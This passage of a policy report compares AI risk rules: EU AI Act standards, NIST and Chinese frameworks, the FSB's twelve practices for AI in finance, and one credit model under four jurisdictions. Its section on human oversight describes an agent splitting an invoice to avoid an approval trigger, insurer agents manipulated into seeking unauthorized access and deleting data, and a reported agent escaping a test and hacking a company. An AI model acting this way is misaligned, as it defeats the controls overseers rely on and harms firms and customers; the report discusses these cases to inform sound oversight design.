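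The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that Anjinho had opened an inquiry into the Commission's oversight of the process. One issue was that the Commission had told the group it could not publish JTC 21's minutes for data protection and copyright reasons. The Ombudsman replied that this raised questions about who takes part and whose interests they represent. On 27 November 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho asked the Commission for greater transparency.

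The standards bodies maintain that the process is open. In their 2025 update, they argued that the enquiry, which any stakeholder can join, ensures "full transparency and inclusiveness". CEN-CENELEC (2026) adds that recognised groups for consumers, workers and other interests have the same rights as other experts in the working groups, and can publish a formal opinion that every voting member sees during the ballot. The consumer group ANEC helped to write EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European trade union confederation, ETUC (2025), reported that JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which surveyed experts in March 2025 on their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is part of the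 bodies' mandatory code of conduct.

These replies address the right to take part better than the ability to do so. Consumer groups are only observers on the main committee and have no vote. Companies have no direct vote either, because the national bodies cast the votes, but large companies, unlike small charities, can afford to send staff to several national committees. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards in development at JTC 21, and the right to comment on them is of limited use to an organisation with one part-time expert.

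The complaint that engineers are making value judgements applies only partly to the risk management draft. The committee chose a method, which already involves a judgement about how to weigh rights, but it left each provider to set the acceptable level of risk. One argument for this arrangement is that the provider knows its product and is legally responsible for it. However, the provider also makes money from the product, and its risk management file is not public. Publishing the committee's minutes would therefore not reveal how much unfairness a particular company had decided to accept.

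Public access to the standards should improve. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024), but in autumn 2026 DIN was selling the risk management draft from €173.40 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed free access to standards written under EU law, wider participation for small firms and civil society, and a cut in the average drafting time from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the plan. Wider consultation usually takes longer, so it may conflict with the aim of faster drafting.

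### The American framework and China's standards

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 9. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under it, an organisation assigns responsibility (govern), works out where a system will operate and whom it could affect (map), tests it (measure), and decides which risks to treat first (manage). The provider of the recruitment tool would do much the same work under the European draft. NIST has also published tables that match parts of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, so a company can reuse evidence.

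Like the European draft, NIST's framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, but its legal consequences differ. A company can adopt only part of the framework, or stop using it, without breaking federal law. State law can still give it some weight. In Texas, a company that finds a violation of the state's AI law through its own review can cite compliance with NIST's generative AI profile in its defence. The framework's content can also change with the government. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

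China has gone further than either in setting numerical requirements. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires providers to test the model with at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Providers use such tests in the security assessments that China requires of services able to influence public opinion.

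European inspectors might want a numerical pass mark like China's, but not the criteria behind it. The Chinese list of risks includes discrimination and infringement of people's rights, which the AI Act also addresses, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A chatbot could lose marks in China for a political answer that European law protects. Countries can share a numerical threshold only if they agree on what counts as harm.

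The Chinese, American and European systems all expect companies to identify risks, test before release and keep records. They match most closely on how organisations should manage AI. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, and American and European companies can be certified against it. This standard has the widest international acceptance, but because it covers an organisation's management, it cannot establish whether a particular product is safe.

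### How the standards reach other sectors

The July 2026 regulation is meant to keep providers from having to do the same work twice. It calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. Manufacturers can include their assessment of AI risks in the risk management they already do under sector rules, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 1 August 2027. Medical device makers stand to benefit because they already keep a risk management file.

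The EU moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, and manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules. One set of requirements could therefore reach several industries through separate laws, but its wording may differ between them because different officials and committees will adapt it.

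Two companies that follow the same risk management standard could also face very different scrutiny. For recruitment tools and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before sale, and a national authority may inspect it later. Outside bodies assess many regulated products and some biometric systems.

The risk management requirement comes from the AI Act, not from the summits. The draft standard describes risk management as a "continuous and iterative process" in a sentence taken almost word for word from Article 9, which the Commission proposed with the rest of the Act before the summits began. The OECD's principles are older and may have helped make the idea familiar, but the method comes largely from product safety law.

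The draft's definition of "international norms of behaviour", taken from ISO's guidance on social responsibility, includes intergovernmental agreements that almost every country recognises. A declaration as widely endorsed as New Delhi's might one day come close to meeting that definition, but it never mentions risk, so it would not help a provider decide how much risk to accept.

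## The Financial Stability Board's sound practices for AI in finance

The EU started with a law and then asked standards bodies for the detail. In finance, governments usually agree on an aim first, then an international committee writes a text, and national law follows. Financial regulators worked this way long before the AI summits, so finance should be one of the sectors where a political promise about AI is more likely to lead to similar rules in many countries.

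### From the G20 to a bank inspection

The process often begins with G20 leaders or finance ministers. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and several other financial centres. The FSB looks for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system, and it coordinates the committees that write detailed standards. The main ones are the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS).

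None of these bodies can make law, so each country has to adopt an agreed text and supervise its own banks. Reviewers from other countries, or from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, then publish an assessment of what each country did. A bad assessment carries no fine, but investors read it, and foreign supervisors may treat the country's banks with more suspicion.

The United States and China both belong to the FSB and the Basel Committee, so financial regulators face less of a trade-off between a strong text and broad participation than the summit hosts did.

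### What happened to the Basel capital rules

The Basel capital rules are the best-known product of this process. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Since 1988 the Basel Committee has asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. A €100 loan with a weight of 100% requires €8 of capital, while a €100 mortgage with a weight of 35% requires €2.80. After the financial crisis the committee wrote stricter rules, Basel III, which G20 leaders endorsed in November 2010. By 2015 every jurisdiction on the committee had capital rules based on Basel III, so banks in Toronto and Jakarta now calculate much the same ratio.

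But the rules are not identical. In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the American version "largely compliant". One reason for the EU's grade was an exemption that lets banks hold less capital against derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments. The grade was made public, but the EU kept the exemption when it revised its rules in 2024.

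Banks can also reach different results under the same rule, because regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky a loan is. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 banks rated the same borrowers. The differences could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% down to 8% or up to 12%, although the effect was smaller for most banks. In 2017 the committee agreed that banks could not use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the agreed start date of January 2023.

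This is a discouraging precedent for AI. Capital is easier to measure than how well a model is overseen, and to get as far as they have, regulators still needed decades, a public grading system and a minimum on the capital requirements that banks' models produce.

### Twelve practices for a bank or insurer

The FSB published its draft practices for AI on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the practices, and Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the working group. The FSB (2026) announced the draft as a contribution to the American presidency of the G20.

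The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents twelve practices as a "menu" for all types of financial institutions. The first four deal with how the whole institution governs AI. The other eight apply to each use of AI, from the first proposal until the institution retires the system.

| Practice | What the institution should do |
|---|---|
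| 1. Strategy | Match its use of AI to its business and to the risks its board accepts |
| 2. Governance | Decide who is responsible for AI and its risks |
| 3. Risk management | Add AI to its existing risk processes and document where it uses AI |
| 4. Adaptability | Update its skills and controls as the technology changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
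| 6. Selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Prefer models that staff can explain, or add other controls |
| 9. Performance | Test each system and monitor it in use |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk, autonomy and complexity |
| 11. Cyber security | Include AI in security exercises and share information about threats |
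| 12. Suppliers | Manage its dependence on outside AI providers and plan for disruption |

An insurer that wants AI to handle claims would first assess the risks, and refusing a valid claim would be among the most serious. It might then find that the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain to customers. Under the eighth practice, it could choose a simpler model, or keep the complex one and have an employee review every refusal, which the FSB calls a "compensating control". The insurer decides which option is appropriate.

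The practices are also meant to be proportionate. A large bank that uses AI in a critical function should do more than a small lender that uses it to summarise documents, and the small lender may leave out practices irrelevant to it. This is sensible, but it means two institutions can both follow the practices while doing very different amounts of work.

Unlike most AI rules, the FSB's text also treats not using AI as a risk. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report on "reduced competitiveness" and a weaker ability to detect cyber threats. For example, a bank that keeps an old fraud filter to avoid validating a new one could lose its customers' money.

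### When an AI agent must ask a person

The tenth practice, on human oversight, changed most visibly between June and October, because of AI agents. Agents can act on other systems, so an error may trigger a payment before anyone has read the output. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey reported active use of agents, including the 29% who were still running pilots.

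The draft already recommended limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB added in the final version that more intensive oversight will be "critical" in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

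Suppose a bank lets an agent pay its suppliers but requires approval for any payment above €50,000. The agent receives an invoice for €60,000 and, having learned that large payments take longer, splits it into two payments of €30,000, neither of which needs approval. A better trigger would be based on the total the agent pays each supplier in a week. The bank would probably also want triggers unrelated to size, such as a change to a supplier's account number or a request by the agent for access to a new system.

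The bank must also have enough people to respond. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a day, 5% of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes, the work takes five hours a day. If the bank tightens the trigger so that 25% need approval, it takes 25 hours. Unless the bank hires more reviewers, the existing ones will start approving payments without reading them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made a related point four days after the FSB's final report, when it listed meaningful human oversight, as opposed to box-ticking, as good practice, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

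A case study in the FSB's report shows why regulators worry about agents that other people can influence. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. An approval trigger helps in such a case only if the software enforces it, because if the agent decides when to ask for approval, someone can persuade it not to ask.

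The draft also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. The idea has some appeal, since banks know how to supervise staff. Like a new employee, an agent needs a manager, limited permissions, a spending limit, and access that ends when it leaves.

The FSB nevertheless dropped the comparison. In the final text, it says firms should instead recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Managers rely on employees to understand that they shouldn't split an invoice in two to avoid a check, but an agent may not understand this. PYMNTS also notes from the report that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains a new tool or receives a new prompt. A bank can assume that an employee it approved in March is much the same in April, but it may need to reassess an agent that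 has been newly connected to the payments system.

The FSB said it had strengthened the text on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions, and agents' particular risks and controls. Other events may have contributed, such as an incident in July, between the two versions, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA lists the incident among those that had alarmed policymakers. DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

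None of the reported changes sets a common threshold. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final text, describes triggers for human approval that each institution sets according to the application's risks. One bank could require approval at €10,000 and another at €1 million, just as the European draft standard would let two providers accept different levels of risk.

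### Whether the practices amount to a standard

The draft states twice that the practices are "not intended to establish an international standard", and the FSB repeated the phrase in slides for a public event in July. According to DIGIT, the final report presents the practices as voluntary and emphasises that they are not binding international standards. DIGIT's paraphrase is slightly narrower than the draft's wording, because a standard can be non-binding, but the message to banks is much the same.

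Under its charter, the FSB's decisions are not legally binding, and the Basel capital rules have no legal force until a country adopts them. Members of the FSB and the Basel Committee have nevertheless committed to implementing agreed standards and accepting reviews. Because the FSB's disclaimer calls its text a menu of practices, members have no new rule to adopt and reviewers have nothing to assess.

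The text also has a different audience. A Basel standard tells national authorities what to require of banks, whereas the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the AI practices directly. A board can therefore start using the practices without waiting for a parliament or regulator to write a rule, but the practices themselves give nobody the power to object if a board ignores them.

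Supervisors may give the sound practices more weight over time. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, predicts that they will influence supervisory practice because they bring together what major regulators already expect. An inspector who finds that a bank has no list of its AI systems could point to the third practice and ask why. The bank would be free to answer that it has a better method, but if inspectors in twenty countries ask the same question, most international banks will keep the list.

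In a longer version of the briefing, which Mondaq reposted, Skadden suggests that multinational firms use the practices as a common global baseline and add whatever each country requires. Skadden also sees overlaps with the EU AI Act and with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risk in finance. A bank could therefore use one inventory and one set of test records for several supervisors. This would be interoperability only at the level of documents, because no regulator has to accept them. According to the draft, following the practices does not excuse firms from local law.

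Seven weeks after the final report, it is too early to know whether the prediction is right. The FCA's examples of good practice resemble the FSB's on governance, oversight and resilience, but they draw on the FCA's own supervision and contact with industry. The FCA proposed no new rules.

### Frontier models and the missing summits

The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that when the FSB released the draft, it said it had not developed the practices to address the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help institutions respond. The draft's executive summary and introduction do not state this exclusion. The introduction describes all twelve practices as generally applicable to all types of AI, and a footnote mentions models that can find security flaws and write working attacks by themselves.

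These statements are compatible if the practices cover a bank's own use of a frontier model but were not designed for the threat such models pose from outside the bank. A bank that builds its customer service on a frontier model should still test it and plan for the supplier's failure. The final report does acknowledge the outside threat. PYMNTS quotes its warning that some advanced models may "materially increase the speed and scale of cyber attacks". The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had already warned about frontier models in August, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026).

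The practices clearly grew out of earlier work in finance. In explaining what they build on, the draft's executive summary and introduction refer to work by the FSB, other standard-setting bodies and financial authorities, and mention no AI summit. The FSB first assessed AI in 2017, six years before the Bletchley summit. In 2024 it said that it, the standard-setting bodies and national authorities should consider whether existing financial rules were sufficient and share good practices across borders, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft, a collection of good practices published two years later, looks very much like a response to that request.

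The American role is also evidence against the summits having led to the FSB's practices. The United States was hostile to global governance of AI at the summits, yet an American official chairs the committee responsible for the practices. The US government seems willing to discuss AI rules internationally when the participants are bank supervisors and the result is voluntary. The practices may have a more distant political origin in the AI principles that G20 leaders welcomed in 2019, which were drawn from the OECD's, but those principles are so general that almost any text on responsible AI would agree with them.

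### AI in the banking, securities and insurance committees

The three specialised committees have moved at different speeds. IOSCO published a report on the uses and risks of AI in capital markets in March 2025 and a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The toolkit is more likely than the report to produce similar treatment in different countries, because it can affect the questions that inspectors ask asset managers.

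In July 2025, the IAIS instead published a paper on how its existing Insurance Core Principles apply to AI. The paper adds no new requirements, but the IMF and the World Bank already use those principles to assess how well a country supervises its insurers. An assessor who finds that a supervisor never asks insurers about their pricing models can criticise this under a principle the country has accepted. The FSB's practices are not tied to assessments in this way, although they cover AI agents in more detail.

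The Basel Committee has mostly covered AI within broader work, such as its May 2024 report on the digitalisation of finance. Its existing risk management principles apply to banks whatever software they use. These principles give supervisors a basis for action, but each supervisor still has to work out what good oversight of a neural network looks like, and national regulators' rules for bank models vary considerably.

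### What firms and critics told the FSB

The FSB (2026) invited comments until 22 July and published the responses, which came from bankers' associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, from insurers, and from smaller groups that work on AI standards.

The large financial firms liked the draft and wanted it to stay as it was. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices based on principles rather than turn them into prescriptive rules. It also wanted the international bodies to coordinate so that firms would not face different expectations from each. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, offered "broad support" and said it was not proposing additional requirements. Consistency is in these firms' interest if it brings no new duties.

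Campbell (2026) reported in July that Bowman, who chairs the responsible committee, also wants regulators to take a lighter approach to low-risk uses of AI. Since Bowman and the biggest banks agree, it is no surprise that the FSB did not turn its menu of practices into a standard.

Others were less satisfied. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, praised the list of risks as comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That praise is limited, because the Board is responsible for the stability of the whole system. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, pointed in its own *Response to Consultation* to the gap between what organisations attest to and what an independent assessor observes. EthicAI sells such assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but its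 point is still fair, because the practices rely heavily on institutions judging themselves.

### The case for a binding standard, and against it

The best argument for binding rules is that good management at every bank does not guarantee a safe financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that risks can arise from firms' collective behaviour even where supervisors have each firm's own risks under control. For example, twenty funds might buy the same forecasting model, and each might test it thoroughly and set a limit on its losses. If the model then advised all twenty to sell the same bonds and they did, the price could collapse even though none of them had departed from the FSB's practices.

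Supplier concentration poses a similar problem. Under the twelfth practice, each institution should consider how concentrated its AI supply is, but a bank cannot easily find out how many of its competitors depend on the same developer. A regulator can find this out if every bank has to report its suppliers in the same format. DORA already requires EU financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers. An international register would have to be mandatory, because a voluntary one would probably miss the firms with the most reason to stay off it.

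The argument against a binding standard is partly about timing. The FSB recommended "synthetic employees" in June and withdrew the idea in October. If the idea had been in a binding standard, and countries had moved at the pace of the Basel rules, they might have spent years writing it into law and more years taking it out. The ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors systemic financial risk, found little consensus on how companies should integrate AI effectively, so regulators would be fixing a method before the companies using AI had agreed on one.

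A binding standard would also need an agreed way to measure compliance. A rule that every lending model must be "95% explainable", for example, would be meaningless until someone defined the percentage. The Basel Committee could require banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets because banks had a common way of counting loans and capital, and even then the banks' models produced different results. In the safety institutes' joint tests, competent teams scored the same AI model differently on the same questions.

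These objections apply strongly to standards for how well an AI system must perform or how closely people must supervise it, but much less to a duty to report which systems an institution uses, who supplies them and what went wrong. Such a duty would not depend on any particular theory of oversight, and the FSB has complained since 2024 about the lack of data on AI in finance. Reporting would also give supervisors the figures they need to decide later whether an approval threshold of €10,000 prevents more losses than one of €1 million. The FSB plans to update its practices as the technology changes, according to DIGIT, but national regulators would still have to write a reporting duty into their rules.

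## One credit-scoring model under four sets of rules

Suppose a bank with its headquarters in Frankfurt makes consumer loans in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and has a large subsidiary in each country outside the EU. It uses the same machine-learning model everywhere to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay) within a year, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If the estimate is above 5%, the software refuses the loan, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer complains.

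Supervisors have long expected banks to validate, document and monitor the models they use to make decisions, a practice called model risk management. Rules written specifically for AI are newer, and most do not yet apply. As of December 2026, none of the four jurisdictions requires AI-specific tests of a credit model. The EU's duties begin in December 2027 and Singapore's expectations take effect in stages from October 2027, while American and British authorities rely on more general rules. For now, applicants whom the software refuses depend on ordinary banking, consumer and data protection law.

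### Why the EU treats a credit score as high-risk

The AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk because a refusal can keep someone from getting a home or a phone contract, and a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination. Fraud-detection systems are exempt. The category covers only individuals, so the bank could use a similar model for loans to companies without taking on the high-risk duties. For this model, the bank cannot claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because scoring a person's finances is a form of profiling. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in June 2026, when William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026) discussed what they would mean for lenders.

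The Frankfurt bank built the model and uses it, so it is both a provider and a deployer under the Act. As provider, it must manage the model's risks, check the training data for bias, write a technical file, assess the model against the Act and register it in an EU database before launch. As deployer, it must assess how the model could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Most private companies are exempt from this assessment, but lenders that score consumers must do it. After launch, the bank must keep logs, monitor the model, report serious incidents and tell applicants that it uses AI. Staff who oversee the model must be able to override it.

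The Act spares banks some of this work. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets most of the Act's quality management duty, though not the parts on AI risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. It can keep the technical file and logs with the records that banking law already requires. In most cases the national financial supervisor, which already oversees the bank, also checks its compliance with the Act.

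The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the two regimes in 2025, focusing on credit scoring. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to have some work to do to fit the regimes together. It told the Commission that financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act. In its 2020 lending guidelines, for instance, the EBA already expected banks to understand their automated models and prevent bias in them.

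The Act can add duties without contradicting existing rules. Slides from the Bank of Finland, which predate the EBA's work, sort the Act's requirements into those a bank meets by following existing rules, those it can build into existing processes, and those that are new. According to the slides, existing law covers most of the Act.

An applicant refused credit in Germany has rights under several laws. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which have applied since 20 November 2026, let the applicant ask for a person to explain and review an automated assessment. From December 2027, the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. The bank should probably use one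 letter and one review procedure to meet all three sets of requirements.

### The American guidance and its footnote

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that bankers know as SR 11-7. It established "effective challenge", in which experts independent enough to be objective criticise a model and have the authority to get it changed. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

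The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main elements of validation. Validators check whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the bank's model predicted that 3% of 10,000 approved borrowers would default, but 450 defaulted instead of about 300, the bank has to find out whether the economy changed, the data were poor or the model was wrong, and may need to recalibrate the model. Staff should keep monitoring the model after launch and record it in an inventory.

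The 2026 guidance is looser than SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance lets the frequency depend on the model and its use. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it and set limits on it in the meantime. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

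A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's current model produces only a number, so the guidance covers it. If the bank replaced it next year with an agent that reads bank statements, questions the applicant and decides, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the decision would be the same and the system much harder to validate. The bank would still have to control the risk because, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, the general expectations for bank risk management still apply to these systems. The agencies also said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

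American law is more exact about what the bank must tell a refused customer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

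To find those reasons, the bank has to work out which inputs pushed the estimate above 5%. Suppose the average applicant has a 3% chance of default and the refused applicant has 8%. If a recent missed payment accounts for three of the five additional points and high credit card balances for the other two, both belong in the letter. However, the official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with either all applicants or those who only just passed, and the two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

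### Britain's general rules

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the FCA supervises how they treat customers. The PRA's principles on model risk, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to rank their models by risk, keep an inventory, have independent staff validate each model and make senior managers responsible. The principles also cover machine learning, and in October 2025 the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply them to AI, according to CMS's *PRA*.

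The FCA relies mostly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice add no rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that they apply to AI a firm has built, bought or acquired as part of another product, including tools that only support a human decision. Under these examples, the bank would test outcomes for different kinds of customer before launch and define when a case must go to a person.

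The FCA's *Addressing Bias in Supervised Machine learning for Financial Services* (2024) refers to existing guidance on the Consumer Duty. Under that guidance, a firm might not be acting in good faith if its AI amplifies bias and so produces worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can justify the difference. Equality law separately prohibits discrimination in lending.

UK law on decisions made by software alone changed on 5 February 2026, according to *UK financial services AI* (Braidwood, 2026), a vendor's guide for financial firms. Lenders may now use these decisions more freely if they let refused customers make their case, have a person review the decision and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

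The FCA tested different explanations of credit decisions on consumers, and its *Credit where credit is due* reports that additional information could make it harder for them to challenge errors. A long explanation might satisfy a lawyer even if the customer overlooks a wrong income figure in it. The bank should therefore test its letter template on customers, by asking them to find a planted mistake, before using it in several countries.

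Unlike the American agencies' guidance, the FCA's covers AI agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA also wants firms to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. If an employee stopped a faulty update that would have refused thousands of creditworthy people, the bank should still report it.

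### Singapore's two start dates

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026, covering every financial institution and every form of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, institutions should have oversight and risk management systems in place from October 2027 and controls covering each system's full life cycle by October 2028. The original draft had proposed giving institutions twelve months to do everything.

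The bank would have to list the model in an inventory, along with its training data, approved uses and the people accountable for it. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that credit decisions need stricter scrutiny than minor uses such as proofreading emails, for which a basic policy is enough. MAS warns that AI could unfairly deny people loans, and it expects controls against harmful bias. The bank should also have an internal process for reporting incidents.

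Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers compliance when it judges how risky an institution is, so a bank has more reason to follow them than to follow the American text. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as less prescriptive than the AI Act but predicted that many institutions would need to do major work to comply.

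Until October 2027 the bank can use the voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that MAS issued in 2018. These recommend explaining to customers, on request, which data affected a decision and how. In March 2026 MAS also published a handbook that 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

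### What the bank can reuse

The table combines current rules with those that the EU and Singapore have scheduled for 2027 and 2028.

| Work | EU | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: classification | High-risk by law | Bank rates the model's importance and risk | Bank ranks the model by risk | Bank rates risk; credit gets stricter scrutiny | Partly |
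| Before launch: documentation | Technical file and EU registration | Inventory and model records | Inventory and model records | Inventory, including data and people accountable | Mostly |
| Before launch: validation | Tests against measures set in advance | Design review and tests, usually before use | Independent validation | Testing in proportion to risk | Mostly, with local data |
| Before and after: bias testing | Data checks and a rights assessment | Discrimination law, but no set test | Equality law and Consumer Duty | Controls against harmful bias | Method only |
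| After launch: monitoring | Logs and continuing checks | Comparison of predictions with results | Checks on performance and customer outcomes | Continuing monitoring | Mostly |
| After launch: explanation | AI's role and main elements of the decision | Specific main reasons, normally within 30 days | Information about automated decisions | On request, under voluntary principles | Calculations, but not letters |
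| After launch: human oversight | Staff able to override; review on request | No general right to human review | Human review of fully automated decisions | Human control in proportion to risk | Partly |
| After launch: incident reporting | Serious incidents to the authority | No AI-specific duty | Significant failures and near-misses | Internal process | Incident log only |
| Supervisor | Usually the national financial supervisor | Federal banking agencies and the consumer bureau | PRA and FCA | MAS | No |

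Most of the overlapping work is duplication that the bank can avoid. It can write one description of the model, test it once for coding errors and keep one global inventory with extra columns for local requirements. But a model validated on German borrowers may not predict defaults in Ohio, so the statistical tests would need local data even if the four rulebooks were identical.

Singapore goes furthest in allowing reuse. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* notes that the draft guidelines let local branches and subsidiaries use a foreign parent's framework for managing AI risk. The final version also allows institutions to rely on existing committees if those committees provide adequate oversight. But none of the four authorities promises to accept another's approval of the model.

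Real conflicts, where obeying one rule means breaking another, are hard to find. The nearest example is bias testing. To check whether the model treats ethnic groups equally, the bank needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. Under strict conditions, EU law allows the use of such sensitive data to detect bias. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race, religion or sex on a consumer loan application, though it makes an exception for certain self-tests. A bank that put an ethnicity question on one worldwide application form could therefore break American law. The bank can avoid this by using different forms, because EU law does not require it to ask the question on a worldwide form.

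The gaps between these rules matter more to customers. An American applicant has a strong right to reasons but no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision. In Singapore, even the explanation depends on voluntary principles. American guidance on models does not cover generative and agentic systems, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore will consult in 2027 on what further guidance to give about agents.

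No authority sets a figure for acceptable bias either. If the model approves 60% of men and 51% of women, the women's approval rate is 85% of the men's. That would pass the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American agencies have used in hiring, but the rule does not determine whether a loan is lawful. In all four places, the bank has reasons to investigate the difference.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

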